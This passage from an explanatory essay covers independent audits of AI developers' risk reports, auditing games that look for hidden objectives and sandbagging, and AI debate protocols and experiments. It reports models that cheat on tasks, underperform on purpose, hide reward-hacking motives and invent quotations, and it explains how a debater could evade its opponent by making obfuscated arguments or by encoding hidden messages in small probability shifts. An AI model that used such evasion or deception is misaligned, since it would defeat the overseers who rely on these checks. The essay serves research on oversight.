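| October 2025 | Unredacted report, written answers, access to staff | Review before publication; it changed nothing |
| March 2026 | Unredacted report, answers to more than two dozen questions | A general veto, which it did not use; METR reworded one point to protect confidential information |
| May 2026 | Non-public supplement, further correspondence | A general veto, which it did not use; no redactions |
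| November 2026 | Private version of the report, extensive other internal data | A right to redact non-public information, with METR free to disclose that it had done so |

A veto can influence a review even if the company never uses it, because a reviewer who wants to publish may soften a criticism. METR says its conclusions and tone did not change in the 2025 publication review, but readers cannot check that. The November terms are better because they let METR tell readers when a redaction affected an important conclusion.

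METR obtained similar terms from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which let it test internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to METR, the companies could decide which non-public evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control.

### Testing the evidence or the reasoning

A survey of 16 Anthropic employees shows how much a reviewer can do with partial access. Anthropic asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Its sabotage report stated that none of them believed this. But five had first answered that it was likely or already possible, and changed their minds only after Anthropic contacted them. METR objected that the statement overstated the result and that the follow-up might have put pressure on staff.

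In later correspondence, Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted that person as a "no", which was misrepresentation whether or not anyone intended it. METR expected Anthropic to correct it. But METR received only summaries of the follow-up conversations, so it could not judge for itself how much pressure staff had felt.

The survey had a larger problem that anyone with the questionnaire could have spotted. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Even a unanimous result would have been compatible with a 40% chance that the model could do the job, so the survey could not show that the risk was very low. METR concluded that the evidence in the report was inadequate. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because it had its own test results and the model had been in public use for months without any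 credible report that it had automated dangerous research.

METR tested much of Anthropic's reasoning and some of its evidence. When METR could run a model itself, it could take independent measurements. On its own software tasks, for example, it found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for the previous model, though it had not run the two tests identically. For training records and staff conversations, it mostly relied on what Anthropic chose to show it. A company that fabricated an internal survey could probably have fooled METR in early 2026, at least for a while.

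The scope of a review matters as much as access. METR's May review left out the report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons. In August, Anthropic disclosed a serious gap in its protections against biological-weapons misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes how filters meant to block dangerous requests did not run on a large group of contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. A reviewer who had only read the omitted sections might also have missed the gap, because finding it would have required checking which conversations passed through the filters.

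Greater access may have made METR harder to satisfy. In its November review, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they could plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The models had also become more capable, so this one disagreement is weak evidence about the value of access.

### Independence without a regulator

Since October 2026, a METR team has had access to Anthropic much like an employee's (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team's six members can use almost the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, 2026). This access should help with questions that a document alone cannot answer, such as whether a filter was running.

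An audit contract does not settle who controls the examiner. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it is too small and Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. The paper also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties might have to decline the audit.

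The point about authority seems stronger than the one about friendships. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence several times, which counts against the idea that its staff are too close to object. But its future access depends on the company it criticises. METR has said it does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, though they have given it free access to models, so the problem differs from the one in Gujarat. Anthropic's trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in how the company is run, can ask for an outside review of a risk report. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) points out that it had not done so for the August report.

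Assigning AI evaluators at random and paying them from a common fund would be harder for a public body than it was in Gujarat, which had dozens of qualified auditors, because few organisations can assess the most advanced models. Back-checks would be harder still. In Gujarat, a college could return to the same chimney and measure the same pollutant with the same equipment. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies rarely make claims anyone can cleanly verify. A second evaluator who reached a different conclusion would therefore not have shown that the first was wrong. Random re-checks look more feasible for narrower facts, such as survey answers, test logs and whether a safeguard was switched on.

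Current rules don't require anything like the Gujarat scheme. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them but doesn't generally require an outside evaluator, although the European Commission can appoint independent experts. The accompanying voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025, goes further. Signatories promise independent external evaluations of serious risks unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

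California's frontier AI law, also from 2025, requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but does not require them to hire any. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects certain employees who report dangers. Employees often expose corporate fraud, so that protection may do more to reveal false evidence than the disclosure rule. Anthropic has also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside evaluators, but the pledge does not by itself settle what those evaluators may see.

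### Auditing games

Researchers can test examiners by planting something for them to find. In an *auditing game*, one team trains a model with a hidden flaw, and other teams try to find it without being told what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*.

They gave the model the objective of getting high scores by exploiting flaws in *reward models*, the programs that score a model's answers during training. First they trained it on invented documents describing dozens of these programs' supposed biases, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of those biases and to conceal its motive. The model also began to exploit biases it had only read about, so it had apparently learned a general objective rather than just a list of habits.

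Four teams had three days to investigate. Three could examine the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data, and all three discovered the objective. Their methods included searching the data, provoking revealing answers and inspecting the model's internal activity. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, failed. Because only one team had such limited access, it is unclear whether access, skill or luck explains the difference.

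METR doubted that much could be learned from the game about subtler problems. Adding chocolate to unlikely recipes is a common, surprising and easily triggered behavior, and it seemed unremarkable that auditors with the training data could trace it. A real developer might also have no document describing the flaw, because nobody planted it.

Later games support some of that caution. Bricken and colleagues (2025) had AI agents audit the same kind of model. A single agent identified the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised this to 42%. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) covers 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. AI auditors did best on these models with tools that generated many varied prompts, and tools for inspecting a model's internals often helped less. Access to the internals is therefore of little use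 to an examiner who can't interpret them. The auditors also had more trouble with models trained on examples of the hidden behaviour than with models trained on documents describing it.

The most discouraging result concerns *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor et al., 2025), one team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and another team tried to identify them but could not do so reliably. Prompting failed when a model imitated a weaker one convincingly, and methods that examined the models' internals were only somewhat more promising. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct example restored its hidden ability. But the same training sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging, so an examiner who took any improvement as proof would have made false accusations.

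## How debate protocols rely on the opponent to catch lies

In AI debate, the examiner is a second model that follows the rules of the debate, where a hired examiner would follow a contract. Computer scientists have written several versions of those rules precisely enough to prove what an honest debater can achieve under them. Their papers usually call the model that defends an answer Alice and the model that looks for something wrong with it Bob. Most of the proofs rely heavily on Bob, and the versions differ in what happens if he says nothing.

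### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Irving and colleagues explain debate with prime numbers. Suppose Alice and Bob are debating how many primes there are below one billion. The right answer is 50,847,534, but Alice says 50,847,535. The judge cannot count them all but can test whether a single number is prime. Alice must say how many lie in each half of the range. The two figures must add up to her total, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob picks a wrong one, Alice splits that half in two, and they continue until only one number is left, after about 30 splits. The judge tests it and finds that Alice's figure is false. If she had given the right count, she could have answered correctly at every split, and the final test would have confirmed her figure whichever halves Bob chose. Truebit and the blockchain fraud proofs settle disputes in much the same way.

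Debate can settle any problem in *PSPACE*, the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, however long it takes. One example is working out perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of moves. A judge working alone can settle only problems that can be solved in an amount of time limited in the same way. If one model shows the judge a proposed solution, the judge can also settle problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as sudoku.

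Two opposed debaters let a judge settle much harder questions, because one debate can stand in for all the debates that might have taken place. Alice's answer is right if she has an opening statement from which she can win however Bob replies, as long as she keeps making her best next statement. There are too many possible exchanges to list, but if both debaters play perfectly, the one that takes place shows who was bound to win. In the same way, a novice can find out which of two Go masters had the better position by letting them finish the game and counting the score.

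Perfect play is a demanding requirement. In the prime example, Bob has to know the true count for every range Alice mentions, and the theorem assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy. They also warn that if Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may tell lies he cannot refute, which is a reason to have the same model argue both sides.

A debater who has no answer to the last statement resigns. In the game with the hidden photograph, if Alice says a pixel is green and Bob declines to reveal it, Irving and colleagues treat this as an admission that she is right. That is reasonable when Bob can see the whole photograph, but with the drug report, his silence about a citation may only mean that he hasn't looked it up.

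### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) sets out protocols in which an honest debater needs to do only somewhat more work than the task itself would take, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge needs to do far less.

In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step of her work, Bob names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks that step against the earlier ones it relies on. The protocol also allows *cross-examination*, in which the debaters and the judge can question separate copies of a model. These copies have not seen the rest of the debate, which would show why a question is being asked, so they can't easily adjust their answers.

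Another version allows for human judgments that vary. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a literature review on whether caffeine helps college students learn. At each step that calls for judgment, Alice states how likely a human would be to agree. She might leave out one study and say that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. Bob can let this pass or stop the debate, in which case the judge asks a sample of human raters about that one question. Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters, and otherwise Bob wins. If Bob never stops the debate, Alice's conclusion stands.

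When steps have uncertain outcomes, a dishonest Alice could pick a long run of outcomes that are each plausible but together extremely unlikely. To prevent this, Alice and Bob each supply a random number, and the two numbers combined decide the outcome. Neither debater can bias the result as long as the other's number is truly random.

The number of ratings grows with the square of K, a measure of how far the conclusion could shift if people's judgments were all slightly different, but not with the length of the review. The number can still be large, since the paper's formula calls for about 20 million ratings of the disputed step when K is 1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues were proving how the number grows, and a practical version could presumably manage with far fewer. One debate is also not conclusive, because the theorem guarantees only that the judge accepts a true claim at least 60% of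 the time and a false one at most 40% of the time. A user would have to repeat the debate and take the majority verdict.

This saves the judge's time but not Bob's. In the proof that false claims lose, an honest Bob repeats the whole computation and compares his figures with Alice's at every step. For the drug report, he would have to look up all 99 citations. If he looks up ten and finds nothing wrong, or looks up none, the report passes just as it would if he had checked all 99 and found no problems.

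During training, Bob has a reason to look for Alice's lies because he scores by catching them. That reason may fade as training succeeds. Irving and colleagues worry that once both debaters are honest, they could forget how to point out lies, so that one of them could go back to lying and win for a while. Keeping a pool of older, less honest opponents or planting errors, as Truebit does, might help.

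Bob's incentives are weaker still after training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose that the models keep debating when people use them, but without human judges, and that users trust Alice's output unless Bob stops the debate. Unless somebody reviews these debates later, nobody rewards Bob for catching a lie or penalises him for missing one or for objecting to everything. Only the habits he acquired in training would make him use his right to challenge well.

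### Flaws that neither side can find

Bob can work hard and still fail to find the flaw in an argument. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described experiments in which people debated physics problems. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, although neither could say where.

A simple example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. A quick test shows that it has prime factors smaller than itself. A dishonest debater can still deny this by choosing some number X and claiming that RSA-2048 has no such factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false. But anyone who could reliably identify a false one could factor the number by asking the same question about smaller and smaller ranges, and no known method can factor it in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater's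 case is called an *obfuscated argument* because it contains an error that the honest debater cannot locate.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for factors. The physics arguments worried them more, because they looked just like honest ones. The debater finds a statement with about a 50% chance of being true, then argues that it is true and that it implies their answer. If the answer is false, at least one of those two claims must be false, but nobody knows which. The debater then defends each claim in the same way. Ten rounds of careful splitting produce 1,024 claims, of which only one is false, so Bob has about a 0.1% chance of finding it by picking at random. He can only tell the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument.

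Honest arguments can also be long and fragile. For the physics problems, Barnes and Christiano found that an honest case reached around 30 statements before the debaters had expanded half of it, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a statement to favour the honest side. Years of experience can justify an expert's confidence in a conclusion even if the expert can't write out an argument that a layperson could verify at every step.

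Their rules also required a debater who wanted to examine a claim further to give up a small part of its score. If neither side was willing, the debate ended. This requirement stops a dishonest debater from asking the same question forever. It also gives a debater with only a 0.1% chance of finding the flaw little reason to give up points for another round.

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments by making Alice write out the whole argument, so that Bob can check every step. This works only for arguments short enough to write out.

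### Making Alice find the mistake

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, reverse the burden of finding errors. Alice still splits her claim into parts, but Bob only has to estimate how likely each part is to be true. Alice then picks one estimate to dispute and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this with smaller and smaller parts until the judge can check one directly. Alice scores only if she named the right direction, and her score is proportional to Bob's error. If she can't fault his estimates, they stand.

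Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten statements. The claim depends on all ten being true, but one is false, and neither Alice nor her opponent, Bob, knows which. Bob can say that the claim is false and that each statement is 90% likely to be true. His estimates are consistent because he is saying that exactly one of the ten is wrong. If Alice picks a statement, says that 90% is too low, and the judge checks it immediately, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time. Her average gain is zero, so making the false statement hard to find doesn't help her.

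But Bob can say the same about a true claim. Alice can then show that he underestimated any statement she picks, but only by ten percentage points, even though he was completely wrong about the main claim. Later rounds carry larger rewards to make up for this, but the increase is enough only for sufficiently *stable* arguments, in which small doubts about the parts create only modest doubt about the conclusion. If each part has at most a small chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρε of changing, so a lower ρ means a more stable argument. For ten statements that must all be true, ρ is 10.

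The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are true, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this errs on the side of safety, and that people should distrust any conclusion that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgments. That seems right for a literature review, but it would be a poor rule for mathematics, where a proof fails if any step does. They suggest having software check mathematical parts instead.

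The guarantee has other limits. It holds on average over many questions, not for each one, and Bob's winning strategy depends on how Alice plays. The bound on his work grows more than eightfold with every additional part, so Alice can use only a few parts at a time. An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that caused a mistake in the main theorem, which three of the authors found and corrected.

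### Random checks of a large argument

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same kinds of problem. Alice splits her claim into parts and says whether each is true. If Bob shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the parts, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise he picks a part at random, and Alice has to split and defend that one. After an agreed number of levels, the judge checks the remaining part.

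Suppose Alice says that most of the research supports a claim, and counts 66 of the 99 published papers in its favor. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support the claim, so she has misreported at least 17 of her 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 1/4 chance of finding one she misreported. Eleven independent picks would catch her at least 95% of the time, even if Bob has no idea which papers to suspect.

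If Alice says instead that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single misreported paper could reverse the majority. If Bob checked one of the 50 at random, he might have only a 2% chance of finding it, and he would have to check all 50 to be sure. So he objects that the argument is too sensitive, which he can prove from Alice's figures without reading any papers.

Li and colleagues measure sensitivity by giving each part a weight, so that any set of errors large enough to reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible total weight of all the parts. With 66 papers in favour, it takes 17 errors to reverse the majority, so each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17 and the total is about 3.9. With 50 in favour, one error is enough, so each gets a weight of 1 and the total is 50. Bob picks parts at random in proportion to their weights. If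 the errors reverse the conclusion, his chance of picking a false part is at least 1 divided by the sensitivity.

Debate reduces the judge's work most when an argument has several levels. Suppose Alice's main claim depends on the verdicts on 99 papers, each verdict depends on 99 pieces of evidence, and each piece of evidence depends on 99 observations. A judge who checked everything would examine 970,299 observations. If the main claim is false and the sensitivity is 4 at every level, one run of the debate has at least a 1/64 chance (1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4) of ending on a false observation. After 191 runs, the chance of catching Alice is at least 95%, and the judge has checked no more than 191 observations.

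Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol could do very much better. If the sensitivity is at least ρ at each of d levels, any protocol that is right 95% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, needs at least 0.9 × ρ^d human judgments. In this example that minimum is 58, and 191 is about three times as many. The limit holds even if Bob is honest and helps the judge. The proof assumes that human judgment is a *black box*, meaning that the only way to learn what a person would say about an observation is to ask. A protocol that could predict some answers from others might need fewer questions, but Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could examine human judgment the way mathematicians can examine a program's code.

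Bob's job here is much easier than in doubly-efficient debate. He has to analyse the structure of the argument and make a random choice, which an ordinary program could often do. Using one would also prevent him from colluding with Alice by picking parts that both know are sound. But the method leaves the judge to detect the lie, so it resembles the random back-checks of pollution readings in Gujarat more than a cross-examination.

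It is also of little use against a few invented citations. The conclusion that the research as a whole shows a drug is safe may be fairly stable. But the claim that all 99 papers in the report exist has the maximum sensitivity, 99, because one fake makes it false. Bob can do no better than look up every paper.

Honest mistakes are another difficulty, because the proof that a truthful Alice always wins assumes that she answers every part correctly. In the three-level example, a liar may fail as few as 1.6% of the final checks. An Alice whose main claim is true but who misreads 2% of the observations would fail more often. A developer would have to tolerate some failures from Alice, but at three levels could tolerate almost none without also tolerating lies.

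The table shows how the rules of the four protocols differ. In all four, the judge makes the final decision on a single question.

| Protocol | Who can challenge | What the judge checks | If nobody challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate (2018) | Either debater | The last disputed statement | The debater with no reply concedes |
| Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | Bob, at any step | The step where he stopped the debate | Alice's answer stands |
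| Prover-estimator debate (2025) | Alice, by faulting Bob's estimates | The last part she picked | Bob's estimates stand |
| Debate with a sensitivity limit (2026) | Bob, by objecting to the argument's sensitivity | The last part he picked at random | A random check still takes place |

### When the judge can't settle the last question

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) points out that the proofs treat the judge's answer to that question as correct by definition. Doubly-efficient debate treats search results and sensor readings the same way. This is a reasonable way to study how few questions a judge needs to ask, but it assumes away much of the problem of fabricated evidence.

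Suppose Bob randomly picks a clinical trial in the drug report. The judge can rule against Alice if the paper doesn't exist or contradicts her. But if the trial's investigators made up their measurements, the paper will match what she said, and the judge will rule in her favour. Another 190 runs wouldn't help, because the judge would make the same mistake every time. John Carlisle often found the signs of fraud in patients' records, which a judge limited to published papers would never see.

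Bob may suspect the forgery. In the formal protocols, he can direct the judge to the right paper but can't change what the judge finds there. A practical version would need to let him bring his own evidence, such as rows of data copied from one patient to another, and the judge would then have to decide whether that evidence was genuine.

Sometimes the judge can't get an answer because the source is confidential or has disappeared. The proofs don't cover this case, since they assume that the judge can always ask. One solution is to borrow a rule from the protocol in the paper by Zhang and colleagues, in which a person questions a single model with no opponent. That protocol rejects the claim if any check fails or if the person runs out of time before enough checks have succeeded. Treating an unavailable source as a failed check would give Alice a reason to cite material that others can open,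 though she would lose some true claims based on private records. For a report on drug safety, that seems a better default than accepting claims nobody could check. English courts did the reverse when they presumed that Horizon's records were reliable.

The judge can misread even a genuine source. Zhang and colleagues show that each additional check makes it harder for a false claim to pass but also gives a true one another chance to fail. If a person carries out each check correctly 98% of the time and every error counts against the claim, a true claim would survive 11 checks only about 80% of the time. They also cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw one step of an argument. The judges caught some bad arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

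Irving and colleagues raised a similar worry by imagining a dispute over a long proof that ends with a judge who knows no advanced mathematics deciding whether one line follows from three others. The judge might manage this by logic alone, without understanding the terms, but they thought only experiments could show whether people do it reliably. In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether their guarantees would hold if the judge were wrong about some questions.

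### True evidence with a slant

Alice can also mislead the judge without saying anything false. In one form of this, seen in Barnes and Christiano's experiments, a dishonest debater made a series of correct statements that together suggested the wrong answer. An honest opponent who had to dispute one statement at a time could not object, because each statement was true. Barnes and Christiano added a question to every round, asking which answer the statements so far supported, so that the opponent could challenge the implication.

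That remedy works when the misleading impression concerns the question under debate. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) consider a debater who wins with the right answer and uses the debate to convey something else. Suppose the question is whether a bridge is unsafe, and it is. Alice can prove this with evidence that also suggests the owners neglected its maintenance. Bob has no reason to bring up the cause because nobody asked about it, so the judge may come to believe the owners were negligent without anyone having tested that claim.

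In doubly-efficient debate, Alice reports a probability at each step, and Bob stops the debate if it differs too much from his own estimate. Both estimates contain some random error, so Bob has to allow a margin. Holland and colleagues show that Alice can use this margin to pass on information by shifting each figure slightly up or down, depending on what she wants to convey. They prove that her chance of winning hardly changes if each shift is less than an eighth of the difference at which Bob objects. If he objected to differences of eight percentage points, for example, she could shift every figure by just under one point. Each shift conveys very little, but the information adds up over a long debate. If she halves the shift, she needs roughly four times as many steps to convey as much.

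If Bob stops the debate over one of these figures, he will lose because the judge will find it accurate enough. Holland and colleagues therefore propose letting him object instead that Alice's figures have drifted in one direction over many steps. Random errors tend to cancel out when averaged, so averaging over 100 steps can reveal a steady push about a tenth the size of the smallest one detectable in a single step. The judge then has to sample human opinion on all 100 steps instead of one. The check covers only persistent drift, so Alice could presumably avoid it by pushing some figures up and others down in a pattern.

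The result concerns how much information a debate's record contains. Holland and colleagues did not test whether such hints change anyone's mind, and a human reader may well miss small shifts in probabilities. Selective use of true evidence is probably the more serious problem. Suppose the drug in the report is safe, and Alice proves it using only trials favorable to one manufacturer's version. All 99 papers exist and she reports them accurately, so Bob would lose any challenge, but the overseer might still come away preferring that manufacturer for no good reason.

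## Debate experiments and who catches the false evidence in them

In the best-known debate experiments, the rules or a computer program showed the judge which evidence was genuine, so the opponent did not have to catch fabrications. The researchers tested whether an opponent could expose false claims about that evidence. More recent experiments train models to win debates, and in some of them the critic invented evidence.

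### Evidence that debaters could not fake

In 2018 Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from a few of its pixels. Two debating programs saw the whole image. One claimed the right digit and the other a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels, which they could not alter. Given six random pixels and no debate, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

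These pairs of figures aren't strictly comparable, because the judge chose among ten digits when working alone and between two in a debate. But the test was hard for the honest debater, since the liar could try all nine wrong digits and won if any of them worked. The honest debater's success depended heavily on making the liar commit to one digit in advance. Without that rule, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the six-pixel games.

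Genuine pixels could still mislead the judge. Debaters could reveal only pixels that formed part of the written digit, so an honest debater could not show that a stroke was missing. Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. An opponent that could cite only the papers already in the drug report would have the same trouble showing what the report left out.

Michael and colleagues used science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. Their 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, acted as debaters and judges. Debaters could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of verified quotes. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, although debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average.

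The consultants quoted slightly more text per round than the two debaters did together. Michael and colleagues suggest that a judge can put little trust in a consultant's unsupported claims, whereas a debater's claim becomes more credible if the opponent fails to refute it. So the opponents in these debates helped by catching misrepresentation rather than invented quotations.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used similar stories but replaced the human debaters with AI models. Debaters marked their quotations, and a program searched the story for the words of each one, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. The program labelled each quotation as verified or unverified, and the team told judges to trust only the verified ones. To make GPT-4-Turbo more persuasive, the team had it write 16 versions of each argument,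 and a second model picked the one most likely to convince the judge.

The table shows how often judges in the two projects chose the right answer out of two.

| Debaters | Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (Michael and colleagues) | Humans | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | Humans | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | Humans | 60% | 78% | 88% |
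| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

GPT-4 was a poor debater in the earlier project. About a third of the text it quoted in debates was text it had already quoted. It was also bad at arguing for wrong answers, so consultancy looked better than it would have with a skilled liar.

### What the quote checker contributed

Khan and colleagues also ran debates in which the models could argue but not quote. The AI judge became less accurate, because a debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. When debaters could only quote, the judge was more accurate than in normal debates. Much of the liar's advantage therefore came from the text that the program did not check.

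Some debaters invented quotations anyway. The team counted a quotation as fake if it was more than seven words long and shared no phrase with the story. GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest debater, produced fewer fakes than Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo. Choosing the most persuasive of several arguments also raised the number of verified quotations. This suggests that inventing quotations no longer helps debaters persuade the judge once the judge can see which quotations failed the check.

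But the labels help only if the judge uses them. Under the team's first instructions, the AI judge gave unverified quotations as much weight as verified ones. When the researchers took finished debates and relabelled one side's genuine quotations as unverified, the judge's accuracy hardly changed. Under stricter instructions, the judge did well when the wrong side's quotations were labelled unverified and badly when the right side's were. Even so, Khan and colleagues report that judges still sometimes believed unverified quotations despite being told not to.

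A judge that follows the labels also depends on the checker being right. A quotation that does not appear in the story is almost certainly wrong, because the story is a complete source, whereas a real case can be missing from an incomplete legal database.

The program also accepts any run of words that appears in the story. If the text reads "nobody believed the captain was a traitor", a debater could quote "the captain was a traitor" and the program would label the quote as verified. Only the opponent, who has read the story, can supply the missing words.

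Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with verifiable evidence. Without it, they write, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge would have no way of finding out. The opponent would know that the story was false and could say so, but couldn't prove it to the judge.

### Why honest debaters lost

Human judges reached the wrong answer in about two dozen of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran. In 46% of these, the honest debater did not use an important argument or piece of evidence from the story. In 38%, the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater. A debate could have several problems, so it could count toward both percentages.

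Some judges ended the debate before the opponent could reply. In a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge decided after a single round, before either debater could answer the other. In another 8%, the judge changed sides and stopped immediately. Judges lost 0.05 points for each extra round, which may have encouraged them to stop early. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring one more round in both situations, which seems an easy fix.

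The later experiments with AI debaters had a similar weakness. Khan and colleagues found that the honest debater had chosen poor quotations in 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong. It often failed to quote a passage in the story that settled the question or disproved the liar's claim. In 26% of these debates, it did not respond adequately to the other side's arguments. The quote checker had removed the need to detect forged quotations, but the judge still depended on the honest debater to search the story carefully.

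Consultancies failed for a different reason. The judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant in 52% of the consultancies judged wrongly in the earlier project and 74% of those in the later one. An opponent largely solves this problem because it can present the evidence itself.

Michael and colleagues expected better debaters to make fewer mistakes when arguing the honest side, but also to be harder to beat when lying. Khan and colleagues tested this with a tournament of 20 AI debaters. Models that were more persuasive overall had a larger advantage when arguing for the right answer, and they made the judge more accurate. When models argued as consultants, without an opponent, the more persuasive ones made the judge less accurate. The result supports debate, but the models had learned in training to be honest and often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer.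 A deceptive model might reduce the advantage of arguing for the right answer.

### When the judge can see everything

Debate has helped judges less when they could see the evidence themselves than when they had to rely on the debaters for it. Michael and colleagues describe experiments from 2022 in which judges had 90 seconds to skim the story in question, and short debates between humans did not significantly improve their answers. Khan and colleagues tried debates between copies of GPT-4 on ten standard tests where a GPT-4 judge could see everything the debaters saw, and debate beat simpler methods on only one.

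*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when an opponent helps a weak judge. The experiments used 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which a solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into another. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it. A critic, the same strong model in a different role, decided whether to agree and gave its reasons. A weaker model then read the problem, the solution and the arguments, and judged whether the solution was right. The consultancy version had no critic.

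Unlike the debaters in the story experiments, neither participant had to defend an assigned answer. This makes consultancy harder for debate to beat, since the lone model didn't have to lie half the time.

The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, the average of an F1 score for recognising right solutions and one for recognising wrong ones, so a judge that approved everything would score badly. The table also shows how often the judge worked through the problem itself before reaching a correct verdict.

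| Strong model and judge | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B (code) | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B (code) | +1.4 points, not significant | 82% | 31% |
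| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (code) | −0.2 points, not significant | 67% | 53% |

In the three successful pairings, the critic mainly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions. The share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. The share of right solutions they rejected stayed about the same, so the critics did not cause many false accusations to succeed. The size of the gain depended partly on the wording of the judge's instructions. With simpler instructions, the first Qwen pairing gained 7.3 points instead of 14.

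In both unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so it had little to contribute. The judge also checked much less when a critic was present. When the critic in the gpt-oss pairing made only one statement, the judge checked in 16% of the cases it judged correctly. Elasky and colleagues describe these judges as summarising the critic's objection like testimony instead of treating it as a claim to verify.

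The judges' scores did not fall when they stopped checking, presumably because the critic's opinion was about as good as their own. But if the critic later missed a forgery or invented an objection, a judge that only summarised its statements would repeat the mistake.

Both problems appeared in the same two pairings, so it is unclear which matters more. Elasky and colleagues also acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The figures on checking in the programming tasks come from roughly 20 transcripts for each type of verdict. Still, the researchers sensibly recommend testing, before using debate, whether the critic beats the judge and whether the judge will check the critic's claims.

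Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the successful pairings, 94–99% of verdicts were the same whether judges saw only the opening statements or the full debate. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant instead of a critic did not close the gap, so more text supporting an answer did not replace an independent check of it.

### Judges with opinions of their own

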